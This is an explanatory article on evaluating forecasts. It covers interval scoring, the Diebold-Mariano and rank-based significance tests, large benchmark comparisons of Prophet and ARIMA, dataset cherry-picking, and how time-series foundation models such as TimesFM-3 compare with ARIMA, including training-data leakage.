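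An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so the analyst can average the pinball loss at its two ends. Here are three intervals for the umbrella sales, each the same on all five test days:

| 80% interval | Coverage | Width | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 20% | 10 | 11.5 |
| 20 to 100 | 80% | 80 | 7.0 |
| 0 to 400 | 100% | 400 | 20.0 |

The widest interval covers every observation but has the worst score. Ebrahim and colleagues average the pinball loss over nine quantiles and divide it by MASE's denominator, which makes it comparable between series. They also report coverage and width. Coverage is more informative when reported by horizon, since intervals that are too wide next week and too narrow next month may average out to exactly 80% coverage.

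### The Diebold-Mariano test

Even two equally good methods will almost never have exactly the same error. The usual test for this comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It works on the difference in loss at each time,

d(t) = L(e1(t)) − L(e2(t))

where e1 and e2 are the two methods' errors and L is the chosen loss, such as the absolute or squared error. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero. With T differences whose average is d̄, the statistic is

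DM = √T × d̄ / σ̂

At the 5% level, the test rejects equal accuracy if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of d(t), which is its ordinary variance plus twice the sum of its covariances with its own earlier values.

Suppose the shop makes 100 forecasts, each one day ahead. Prophet's absolute error is 2 items larger than ARIMA's on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 8. If the differences are independent, DM is 10 × 2 / 8 = 2.5, and ARIMA's lead is significant. If each difference has a correlation of 0.6 with the previous day's, 0.36 with the one two days before, and so on, the long-run variance is four times as large. DM then falls to 1.25, because the 100 days contain only as much information about the average as 25 independent days.

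The test allows errors that are biased, not normally distributed, and correlated with each other. It mainly requires that the differences d(t) have a stable average and variance, and that their correlations die out quickly. Franses (2015) finds in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that MASE fits this framework, while various other measures do not.

Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that as the correlations become more persistent, the test first loses the ability to detect real differences and, beyond a certain point, often indicates a difference where none exists. Simple benchmarks can cause this persistence. Their example compares a one-lag autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, whose errors persist for as long as inflation stays away from 2%. The test did not reject equal accuracy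 even at short horizons, where the constant was less accurate. A good method's advantage can therefore be harder to detect against a poor benchmark than against a decent one.

Long horizons also complicate these tests. Forecasts made 90 days ahead on two successive days cover almost the same future, so even the best possible method's errors can be correlated when they are up to 89 days apart. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) find in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the standard variance estimate for such forecasts is often negative in small samples. The test statistic then can't be computed, and a study has to state what it used instead.

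### Why one long path is not many trials

A test from a single origin is worse because all its errors accumulate from the same starting point. On a random walk, the errors on days 89 and 90 share 89 daily changes, so their correlation is 0.994. The errors also grow with the horizon, so the differences lack the stable variance that the test needs.

For example, suppose one method forecasts that a stock price will stay 1 above its latest value, and another that it will stay 1 below. If the price is a random walk, the methods are equally accurate on average. When the price has moved by x since the forecasts were made, the squared error of the low forecast exceeds that of the high one by (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² = 4x, so the difference in loss is also a random walk. If the price rises early, the high forecast will probably be more accurate on most of the remaining days. A test that treated 90 such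 days as independent would find a "significant" difference in roughly nine cases out of ten, and more often with several hundred days.

The shop can run into the same problem. If its competitor's closure leaves Prophet's forecasts 60 items too low on all 90 days, those 90 errors are one mistake with one cause. To see how often such mistakes happen, the shop would need forecasts from more origins rather than more days on the same path, so the rolling-origin evaluation matters for testing as well as for fairness.

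Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, points out that adding a second horizon gives less information than doubling the test period. Testing each horizon separately also makes false positives more likely. With 23 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 69%. Quaedvlieg proposes two tests that consider all horizons jointly. The first checks whether a method is better at every horizon. The second checks whether it is better on a weighted average, so gains at some horizons can offset losses at others. Both tests are valid for models re-estimated on a rolling window of constant length, but not on an expanding window.

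### Tests over many series

When a study covers many series, it can treat each series as one trial. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between two methods' errors on every series, ranks the differences by size, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. Ebrahim and colleagues used it instead of the Diebold-Mariano test because their simulated series were independent of each other. They had planned to use Diebold-Mariano on their real data but dropped it because three forecast origins per series were too few to detect a difference.

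Real series are seldom independent. If a shop tests forecasts of sales for 500 products over the same December, one snowstorm can affect all of them, so the 500 results may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent trials.

To compare more than two methods, researchers often use the Friedman test, which asks whether the average ranks differ at all, followed by the Nemenyi test, which finds the pairs that differ. With k methods and N series, two average ranks must be further apart than

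q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where q depends on k and the significance level. For five methods at the 5% level q is 2.73, so the required gap is 0.61 with 100 series and 0.06 with 10,000. In very large collections, a difference too small to matter in practice can therefore be highly significant. These tests also inherit the weakness of ranks, which is that they ignore how much a method wins by.

Each additional test creates another chance of a false positive. Ebrahim and colleagues ran 108 tests against each classical method, so if no real differences existed, about five would come out significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below about 0.0005. This keeps the risk of even one false positive below 5%, but misses many real differences. Ebrahim and colleagues chose the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected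 share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one below 0.05 × its position / 108. That result and all those before it count as significant. The threshold for the tenth smallest p-value, for instance, is about 0.0046.

### What to report besides the winner

Suppose the shop's analyst runs ARIMA, Prophet and the seasonal naive forecast from 12 origins and finds average MAEs of 59.2, 54.2 and 68.6. Prophet wins, but a fuller (invented) table says more about when to use it:

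| | ARIMA | Prophet | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, days 1 to 7 | 38 | 45 | 52 |
| MAE, days 8 to 90 | 61 | 55 | 70 |
| Average of forecast minus actual | −14 | +3 | −20 |
| Coverage of the 80% interval | 91% | 72% | 84% |
| Average width of the interval | 260 | 150 | 290 |
| Failed fits | 2 | 0 | 0 |

ARIMA is the better choice for ordering next week's stock. Its forecasts tend to be too low and its intervals are too wide, while Prophet's intervals are too narrow. Comparing their pinball losses would show which method has the better intervals overall. Two of ARIMA's 12 results come from whatever forecast replaced it when the model failed to fit.

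The table should show whether a method forecasts too high or too low, because sign conventions for bias differ. *Phorecaster365* subtracts the actual value from the forecast, while Hewamalage and colleagues do the opposite, so their biases have opposite signs for the same forecasts. A study of many series should also report the bias for each series in the table, since a method that forecasts far too high in one region and far too low in another can have an average bias of zero.

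A reader also needs the size of the difference between the methods and its uncertainty, the number of forecast origins and series behind it, and the number of tests the researchers ran. If they used the Diebold-Mariano test, they should name the loss function and the variance estimator. The table should also report how many values were undefined, for example how many days MAPE leaves out because the shop was closed.

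## Does Prophet beat ARIMA when many series are tested?

In tests on hundreds or thousands of series, Prophet has usually had larger errors than ARIMA. Prophet did better in the paper that introduced it, but that test used a single series.

### The original evaluation

In Taylor and Letham's test on Facebook events, Prophet beat four automatic procedures at every horizon up to 180 days. The nine forecast origins were only three months apart, so the longer test periods overlap and provide less evidence than nine separate ones would. The series also suited Prophet, which Taylor and Letham designed for changing trends, several seasonal cycles and moving holidays. It had weekly and yearly cycles, a dip around Christmas and New Year, and a change of trend in its last six months. Taylor and Letham present it as typical of business data with these features.

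Taylor and Letham's main argument for Prophet was that non-specialists can use it, more than that it is accurate. Companies need more forecasts than their few specialists can produce, while many other analysts know the product well but have no training in time-series models. To improve an automatic ARIMA forecast, an analyst has to change settings such as the maximum orders, which Taylor and Letham say a typical analyst won't know how to do. In Prophet, the same analyst can enter the market size as a ceiling on growth, a product's launch date as a changepoint, and a list of holidays. Taylor and Letham also propose testing every model on past data and flagging forecasts with unusually large errors, so that analysts can focus on those.

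"Forecasting at Scale" offers "only anecdotal empirical evidence" that an analyst's adjustments to Prophet improve accuracy. The larger tests don't settle whether such adjustments help, because they ran Prophet automatically, without an analyst who knew the individual series.

### Nixtla's tests

The largest test comes from Nixtla, whose StatsForecast library competes with Prophet. Nixtla's *AutoARIMAProphet Adapter* reports results for more than 100,000 series from the M3, M4 and tourism competitions, plus one series of daily page views for the American football player Peyton Manning, which Prophet's developers use as an example. The program chose ARIMA's orders by AIC and Prophet's settings by cross-validation on past data. ARIMA's MAPE was 17% lower than Prophet's and its sMAPE 15% lower, and Prophet took 37 times as much computing time.

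Nixtla says that ARIMA is more accurate "in most cases", and *Forecasting Benchmarks and Practice*, a practitioner's blog post, notes that Prophet had the lower percentage error in some of Nixtla's comparisons. The page-view series is the kind of data Prophet is meant for. According to *Facebook's Prophet uses Stan* (2017), visits peak on and after match days (Sundays and Mondays), and the trend bends down after Manning's retirement. But one series has almost no effect on an average over 100,000 series.

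That average mostly reflects data that Prophet was not designed for. In a review for Data Science Central, the forecaster Peter Cotton points out that Facebook recommended Prophet for hourly, daily or weekly data with several strong cycles. Of M4's 100,000 series, 95,000 are yearly, quarterly or monthly. Yearly data have no seasonal pattern, so Prophet can only fit a trend line with bends.

Nixtla also published a comparison on M4's daily, weekly and hourly series. Prophet's disadvantage was even larger there, although these series should have suited it better. The table gives each method's MASE.

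| M4 data | Series | Nixtla's ARIMA | pmdarima | R's auto.arima | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4,227 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 4.46 | 14.26 |
| Weekly | 359 | 2.34 | 2.47 | 2.58 | 7.29 |
| Hourly | 414 | 0.92 | failed | 1.02 | 1.78 |

The choice of ARIMA program matters here too, since R's error on the daily data was 37% higher than Nixtla's. But Prophet's error was more than three times R's, so ARIMA beats Prophet with any of these programs.

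Nixtla's Prophet setup probably explains part of the gap on the hourly data. Nixtla's *AutoARIMA Comparison (Prophet and pmdarima)* gives the full code for a smaller test on 16 hourly series. The code tries 80 combinations of Prophet settings on the last 48 hours of the training data and keeps the best, which accounts for much of Prophet's computing time. The data file numbers the hours instead of dating them, so the code assigns invented dates starting on 1 January 1970, which means Prophet can't use holidays.

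The code also switches on the yearly seasonal curve, although each series has only about 700 hours of data, or 29 days. Prophet builds this curve from ten pairs of sine and cosine terms, and even the fastest pair takes 36.5 days to complete a cycle. Because the data don't cover a full cycle of any pair, the fitted curve may push the forecast in a direction unrelated to the season. Prophet's automatic setting leaves the yearly curve out when there are less than two years of data.

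Prophet's MAE on the 16 series was 1,059, and ARIMA's was 680. A few series with large values dominate both averages. Two of the series, on which the MAE was only 39 for Prophet and 20 for ARIMA, contribute less than 0.5% of either method's total error.

### Tests by other researchers

Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020) tested Prophet and ARIMA on the daily sales of 6,032 shops on an e-commerce site in *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*. They forecast seven days ahead in ten separate test weeks. They tried every combination of p, d and q from 0 to 2 with a weekly period for seasonal ARIMA, and 72 settings for Prophet.

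| Measure | Seasonal ARIMA | Prophet | Moving average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 79.1 | 82.2 | 79.3 | 72.2 |
| MAPE | 31.8% | 41.5% | 34.8% | 26.7% |
| Quantile loss | 0.165 | 0.194 | – | – |

Prophet came last of seven methods on RMSE and MAPE, behind even an average of the last few days' sales. The difference in RMSE is small compared with the spread of about 17.5 across the ten weeks, though both methods were tested on the same weeks, so a difficult week would have raised both errors. The difference in MAPE is much clearer, and since RMSE depends mostly on the largest shops, Prophet may have done worse mainly on the smaller ones.

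Jung and colleagues made two decisions that removed possible advantages for Prophet. They left out holidays because they couldn't identify all the relevant events. They also kept only shops that made sales every day from January 2019 to September 2020, so Prophet's ability to handle missing days could hardly help. According to them, Prophet did poorly because it doesn't directly use recent data points and the seasonal patterns in these shops were neither smooth nor consistent.

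*Forecasting Benchmarks and Practice* reports a similar result for about 3,000 monthly store sales series. ARIMA and two exponential smoothing methods were more accurate than Prophet on average. Prophet was the best of the four on roughly 13% to 14% of the series, compared with the 25% expected if all four were equally good. Monthly totals contain no weekly cycle, so this test did not suit Prophet either. On M3, Nikolaos Kourentzes compared Prophet with exponential smoothing rather than ARIMA and found Prophet almost 16% worse at best and almost 44% worse at worst, as quoted by Data Science Central.

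Prophet did better than ARFIMA, a version of ARIMA in which d can be a fraction, at forecasting river flow. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2018), in *Large-scale assessment of Prophet for multi-step ahead forecasting of monthly streamflow*, fitted eight methods to the monthly flow of 513 US rivers from 1980 to 2012 and forecast the 12 months of 2013. They removed the seasonal pattern before fitting Prophet and ARFIMA and added it back afterwards. Prophet had the best average rank by RMSE, at 3.87, compared with 4.18 for ARFIMA.

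The win is very narrow. A forecast that repeated each month's long-run average had an average rank of 3.95, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe the differences between the methods as mostly small. Four of the eight methods were versions of Prophet, three of them with rainfall or temperature as extra inputs, and near-duplicates like these can distort average ranks. All 513 forecasts cover the same year, so an unusual year could favour the same method on many rivers.

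More recent benchmarks often leave Prophet out. The 2026 MetaARIMA study did not include it, nor did temporalcv's *Benchmark Results*, a December 2025 run on 4,773 M4 series.

### Why Prophet loses on strongly autocorrelated series

Suppose a series consists of a calendar curve plus a deviation u(t) that carries over from one day to the next:

u(t) = φ u(t−1) + e(t)

Suppose also that both methods know the curve exactly. Prophet forecasts only the curve, so its error h days ahead is the whole deviation on that day. A regression with ARIMA errors also uses the latest deviation. If sales are 50 above the curve today and φ is 0.9, it adds 45 to tomorrow's forecast, 24 to the forecast a week ahead and 2 to the forecast a month ahead. Its RMSE at horizon h equals Prophet's multiplied by

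√(1 − φ^(2h))

The table shows how much lower than Prophet's this makes ARIMA's RMSE.

| φ | 1 day ahead | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 64% | 33% | 9% |

Prophet's disadvantage is therefore largest at short horizons and on series whose deviations last a long time. This fits most of the results above. Jung and colleagues forecast only seven days ahead, where the latest sales are still useful. In the river study, the forecasts reached 12 months ahead, and an unusually high flow in December would probably do little to help predict the following summer's flow.

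When φ is close to 1, the series is almost a random walk and its latest value is nearly the best possible forecast. Many of M4's daily series seem to behave like this, since the naive forecast was the most accurate method on them in temporalcv's run. This makes it less surprising that Prophet's error on the daily data was more than four times ARIMA's.

Cotton tested Prophet on a single series of hospital waiting times, recorded every 15 minutes. Repeating the last value gave a better forecast than Prophet one step ahead, but Prophet began to help at longer horizons.

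Errors in the trend are another cause, and unlike the deviations in this example, they grow with the horizon. In one of Cotton's examples, Prophet extended a falling trend until it forecast negative waiting times at Newark Airport. Cotton attributes this kind of error partly to the last 20% of the data having no influence on the trend, but these data do affect its final slope.

### Where Prophet gains

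Prophet has an advantage when calendar effects explain much of the variation and the competing ARIMA model omits them. Suppose the shop's sales follow a smooth yearly curve that averages 500 items a day and peaks at 600 on 15 December. On 2 October the curve is at about 529. An ARIMA model with a weekly period, one ordinary difference and no constant repeats the weekly pattern at roughly that level until the end of the year. By mid-December its forecasts are 71 items a day too low, and the average shortfall over the 90 test days is about 50 items a day. Prophet avoids this error if it has estimated the curve correctly from the two earlier years.

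Moving holidays cause forecast errors even for a method that models the yearly cycle. Suppose the shop sells 400 extra items on the day before Easter, which was 19 April in 2025 and 4 April in 2026. A forecast for 2026 that repeats last year's sales by date is 400 too low on 4 April and 400 too high on 19 April. With a list of holidays, Prophet puts the extra sales on the right day.

Missing days matter when the analyst handles them carelessly. Suppose a shop closes for repairs from Saturday 20 September to Monday 29 September 2025, and the analyst deletes those ten rows. A model with D = 1 and period 7 uses the value from seven rows earlier, which across the gap is more than a week earlier. If the model has no other terms, its forecast for Saturday 4 October is the sales figure from Wednesday 17 September, and it repeats that figure on all 13 Saturdays through the end of December. If Saturdays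 normally sell 200 more than Wednesdays, each of these forecasts is about 200 too low. Prophet uses the actual dates, so the gap doesn't shift its weekly pattern.

A better ARIMA specification removes most of these advantages. Fourier terms and holiday indicators give ARIMA the same calendar information as Prophet, and R's arima function can fit a series with gaps if the analyst keeps the missing days as blanks. Data Science Central describes a test by Hideaki Hayashi in which Prophet captured a seasonal pattern that auto.arima missed. Once Hayashi added a yearly cycle to the ARIMA model, it easily beat Prophet, at least on that series.

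### Why competitions include simple methods

In the first M-Competition, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues found that complex methods, including Box-Jenkins, were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones such as exponential smoothing. Later competitions were larger, with 3,003 series in M3 and 100,000 in M4. The M4 organisers used automatic ARIMA as a benchmark, along with naive forecasts and several kinds of exponential smoothing. *Can Time Series Forecasting Be Automated?* (Sreedhara and Vanschoren, 2024) describes a similar change across machine learning, from comparing two methods on one dataset to comparing many methods on data from different fields.

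A comparison between ARIMA and Prophet can be misleading unless it includes a simple method. On M4's daily data, ARIMA had a MASE of 3.26 against Prophet's 14.26, but the naive forecast won in temporalcv's run. This suggests that ARIMA improved little, if at all, on repeating the latest value on such data, and that Prophet did much worse than a method with no parameters. In the river study, the monthly averages did almost as well as Prophet, so Prophet's lead has little practical value.

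### How the choice of datasets can produce a winner

Prophet was more accurate than ARIMA on the rivers but less accurate on Jung and colleagues' shops, so two people who each tested only one of these datasets could report opposite conclusions, both with correct figures.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's rank. They ranked seven classical methods, including ARIMA, and six neural networks by sMAPE on 13 benchmark datasets. Prophet was not included. For each method, they then looked for the selection of datasets that would make it rank highest. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, so each method has many chances to rank well.

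| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Roque and colleagues say most studies report results on four datasets. Depending on which four are chosen, 6 of the 13 methods could come first and 10 could reach the top three. A method is included in these counts if even one selection of datasets puts it there, so the counts measure how much freedom a researcher has to produce a winner, not how often published winners are wrong. Roque and colleagues also estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

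Selecting which datasets to include helps some methods more than others. Two of the neural networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. With the right choice of datasets, Informer could rank first overall across five and TCN across six. Exponential smoothing tied with the neural network NHITS for the best median rank, but its rank varied less, apart from one dataset where it came twelfth.

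*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows that choosing which datasets to report can make even a bad method look good. It concerns classification, in which a program assigns each series to a category, usually by finding the most similar known series. The researchers invented a method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them. Tests on the whole archive confirmed that this is a bad idea, but it beat the standard method on all 20 datasets they chose to report.

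They add that an outsider can't tell whether researchers chose their datasets before or after seeing the results. Researchers can avoid this doubt by using a whole collection of datasets, or by publishing their list before running any forecasts.

### What one or two series can show

Cotton's review found that the favourable reports on Prophet all seemed to involve one or two series, usually with ARIMA as the only competitor. They covered subjects such as Bitcoin prices, air pollution and passenger traffic. The air pollution series contained one enormous spike, which in Cotton's view made RMSE "something of a lottery".

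We would expect such reports even if Prophet usually loses. Suppose Prophet is more accurate than ARIMA on 30% of all series. If 100 research teams each test one series at random, about 30 will find that Prophet wins. A team that tests two series has a 51% chance of finding that Prophet wins on at least one, and a 9% chance that it wins on both. If teams publish mainly when the newer method wins, readers will see mostly those results.

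Two wins out of two are also very weak evidence that a method is better in general. If both methods were equally likely to win on each series, one or the other would win both half the time. Even a method that won every time would need six independent series before a two-sided test at the 5% level rejected equal performance.

A test on one series can still refute a universal claim, such as that Prophet never beats ARIMA, and show how a particular error arises, as with the negative waiting times. It may also be enough for someone who only wants to forecast one shop's sales, who learns more from 12 forecast origins on that shop's data than from 100,000 series about other things. But it doesn't show how often Prophet would win elsewhere, and neither does Shapiro and Panvelwala's study, which uses two datasets.

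## How do foundation models compare with a well-specified ARIMA?

Time-series foundation models forecast new series without further training. Their developers usually include ARIMA in the results tables because ARIMA users want to know whether the new model is more accurate.

Ebrahim and colleagues studied this question using TimesFM-3, which Google Research released on 31 August 2026. TimesFM-3 divides a series into patches of 32 points, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and combines these lists in 20 layers. It returns nine quantiles for each future step, with the median as its forecast. It uses the same 330 million parameters for every series, whereas ARIMA estimates a few coefficients from each series.

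### Nine simulated processes

Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series, 200 for each of 36 scenarios. Each scenario paired one of nine known processes with one of four lengths (24, 48, 96 or 200 observations). Every method forecast the next 12 steps. The table gives the average MASE of automatic ARIMA and TimesFM-3 at the shortest and longest lengths.

| Process | ARIMA, 24 | TimesFM-3, 24 | ARIMA, 200 | TimesFM-3, 200 |
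|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 1.57 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Sudden jump in level | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| S-shaped growth | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Occasional demand | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
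| AR(1) with changing volatility | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 scenarios, and classical methods had the lowest in 20, including 10 for automatic ARIMA. Compared directly with automatic ARIMA, TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate in 11 scenarios and significantly less accurate in 9. The other 16 showed no clear difference, although the study could rarely detect differences below about 6%.

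Four of TimesFM-3's 16 wins came from the occasional-demand process, in which about 70% of the values are zero. Always forecasting zero had an even lower MASE, and ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 on squared errors at every length. These four wins are poor evidence that TimesFM-3 would help with ordering stock.

TimesFM-3's greater strength was that it never performed very badly. The next table shows each method's error divided by that of the best method in the same scenario.

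| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the 24-month seasonal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of ARIMA, AutoETS and Theta | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

Ebrahim and colleagues decided to calculate these ratios after freezing their protocol, so they treat the ratios as descriptive rather than as a test of a prediction. They also found that other foundation models were less consistent, with worst ratios of 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

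### The right model may be impossible to estimate

Automatic ARIMA had its worst result on 24 months of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, which should have suited it. The process is

(1 − 0.6 B) (1 − 0.5 B^12) (1 − B^12) y(t) = e(t)

Seasonal differencing turns the 24 months into 12 year-on-year changes. To estimate the seasonal coefficient of 0.5, the program has to compare changes 12 months apart, and the 12 changes include no such pair. With 48 months, there are 36 changes and 24 such pairs.

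Automatic ARIMA selected no seasonal models with 24 months of data and only seasonal models with 48. From 48 months on, its error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that a method needs enough data to estimate the right model, as well as having that model among its candidates.

This is only part of the explanation, because the seasonal naive forecast is also an ARIMA model and has no coefficients to estimate. Automatic ARIMA rules out seasonal differencing on such short series, so it couldn't choose this model. On 24 months of data, the seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 1.03 on the seasonal ARIMA process and 1.14 on the seasonal smoothing process, both lower than TimesFM-3's. The worst ratio of 2.22 therefore reflects a weakness of automatic selection that an analyst who knew the data were strongly seasonal could have avoided.

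Ebrahim and colleagues also measured how much accuracy ARIMA loses when its orders are chosen automatically. They gave ARIMA the true orders of the four ARIMA processes, so it only had to estimate the coefficients. This version beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 scenarios. On the three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, choosing the orders automatically raised ARIMA's error by 10% to 14%. This test shows the best ARIMA could do on these data, but users should not expect the same accuracy because nobody knows the true orders of a real series.

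### Telling the classical methods the seasonal period

Ebrahim and colleagues tested whether ARIMA led on seasonal data because it was given the seasonal period. They gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year, encoded as a sine and a cosine. TimesFM-3's error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios, so a lack of calendar information, at least in this form, probably doesn't explain ARIMA's lead.

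They then withheld the information from the classical methods, which could use a period of 12 only if a statistical test detected seasonality. The test requires at least three cycles. Each series in this experiment also had its own randomly drawn parameters. The smallest worst ratio among the classical methods fell from 2.12 to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55.

ARIMA's ratio fell because the best competitor was now worse, not because ARIMA's forecasts had become more accurate. On 24 months of the seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA's MASE was still 2.30. Without the seasonal period, the seasonal naive method's MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26, which left TimesFM-3 as the best method at 1.45. A method's worst ratio therefore depends heavily on which other methods the study includes and what information they receive.

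### Longer horizons and real series

TimesFM-3's consistency did not hold at longer horizons. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to 48 steps, its worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for automatic ARIMA. These figures leave out S-shaped growth, where TimesFM-3 did much worse. On the longest series from this process, growth had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, but TimesFM-3 forecast a decline to 128 on average by step 48, and Chronos-2 forecast a decline to 146. TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. The researchers couldn't determine why the foundation models forecast a decline.

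On real data, the two methods were closer. Ebrahim and colleagues sampled 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least 120 training observations and forecast up to three test periods for each. The average MASE was 0.914 for TimesFM-3 and 0.923 for automatic ARIMA, and the difference was not significant. They also repeated the forecasts for the official test period with shorter histories.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
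|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Average of ARIMA, AutoETS and Theta | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With 24 months of data, ARIMA's error was 12% higher than TimesFM-3's, but with the full history it was only 1% higher. The seasonal naive method was the least accurate at every history length. An analyst with a short history has to judge whether the seasonal pattern is strong enough to repeat.

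The average of three classical methods' forecasts was as accurate as TimesFM-3 on the full histories. Four of the original 2018 M4 entries had lower errors than any of the foundation models. How foundation models rank against classical methods depends on which classical procedure is used in the comparison, as with MetaARIMA's results against three other foundation models.

### When the test data are in the training data

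M4 is public, so a foundation model may have trained on it. The original Chronos models, for example, were trained on all but the last 18 observations of M4's monthly series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways training can give a model information about its test data.

Direct leakage occurs when the same dataset appears in both training and testing. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the publications on 22 foundation models. Only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Overlaps are hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. One collection of electricity data appears under three names.

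The second is indirect leakage, where a model trains on other series that reacted to the same events. To test this, Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small neural network on seven stock indices and 477 unrelated series. For one version the stock data ended in December 2019, before the pandemic, and for the other in December 2020. Neither version trained on the S&P 500, which both then forecast through 2020. Up to 1 May, the version that had trained on the crash had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the other. After that, their errors were almost the same.

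ARIMA can't benefit from either kind of leakage if the analyst fits it only to values from before the forecast origin. Contamination therefore tends to favor foundation models in comparisons with ARIMA, but the size of this effect in published comparisons is largely unknown.

Overlap between training data and the test period may explain some of foundation models' surprisingly large wins over ARIMA. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) forecast New Zealand's annual growth rates one quarter ahead. For goods-producing industries from 2020 to 2022, the average error was 8.73 percentage points for automatic ARIMA and 2.73 for the base version of Moirai, a foundation model. They credit foundation models with adapting to the disruptions of that period. But no model could have predicted the first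 lockdown from past growth figures, and the test years came before the foundation models' release. Moirai could have trained on these figures or on series that reacted to the same events.

Simulated series prevent both kinds of leakage, because they did not exist during training and share no real events with the training data. A model may still have trained on similar artificial series, and TimesFM-3's training data did include synthetic ones. Results on simulated data also may not carry over to real data. Ebrahim and colleagues tried to predict TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA on each M4 series from its results on the most similar simulated series. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual advantage.

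Meyer and colleagues recommend testing on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. Ebrahim and colleagues did something close to this with 101 US macroeconomic series, which they forecast from January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented training data end in November 2023. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540, but TimesFM-3's average of 0.607 was not significantly higher. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it continued recent movements too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. All the forecasts cover the same 18 months of one economy, so they aren't 101 independent tests.

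### Limiting ARIMA to a rival's input window

Many machine-learning benchmarks let each forecast use only a fixed number of recent observations. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) applied such a limit to ARIMA and compared it with graph neural networks, which forecast many locations at once using the connections between them. Unlike foundation models, these networks train on the benchmark's own data.

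Martin and colleagues allowed only ARIMA models with p + d ≤ H, where H is the number of past values the networks received. For example, an ARIMA(3,1,0) uses the last four values, because its three lags are changes between consecutive values, and calculating three changes takes four values. That is the most the four-week window for their chickenpox data would allow.

The rule still doesn't fully equalise the information because it ignores the moving-average terms. The latest error depends on the previous forecast, which depends on still older data. An ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −0.7 has p + d = 1, yet 24% of the weight in its forecast falls on values more than four steps old. Preventing this requires restarting the error calculation within each window. The rule also leaves out seasonal orders. For daily page views, the window was eight days and the seasonal period seven, so a model with P = 1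 and D = 1 would use data at least 14 days old.

The table gives the mean squared error on the chickenpox and page-view data.

| Method | Chickenpox cases | Page views |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.827 | 0.479 |
| ARIMA with Fourier terms | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| GConvGRU (graph network) | 0.779 | 0.443 |
| Graph WaveNet (graph network) | 0.799 | 0.431 |
| LSTM (network without connections between locations) | 0.825 | 0.504 |

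On the chickenpox data, ARIMA was less accurate than both graph networks until Martin and colleagues added a yearly seasonal pattern to it. They acknowledge that this pattern gave ARIMA information that most of the networks lacked. On the page-view data, the graph networks remained more accurate.

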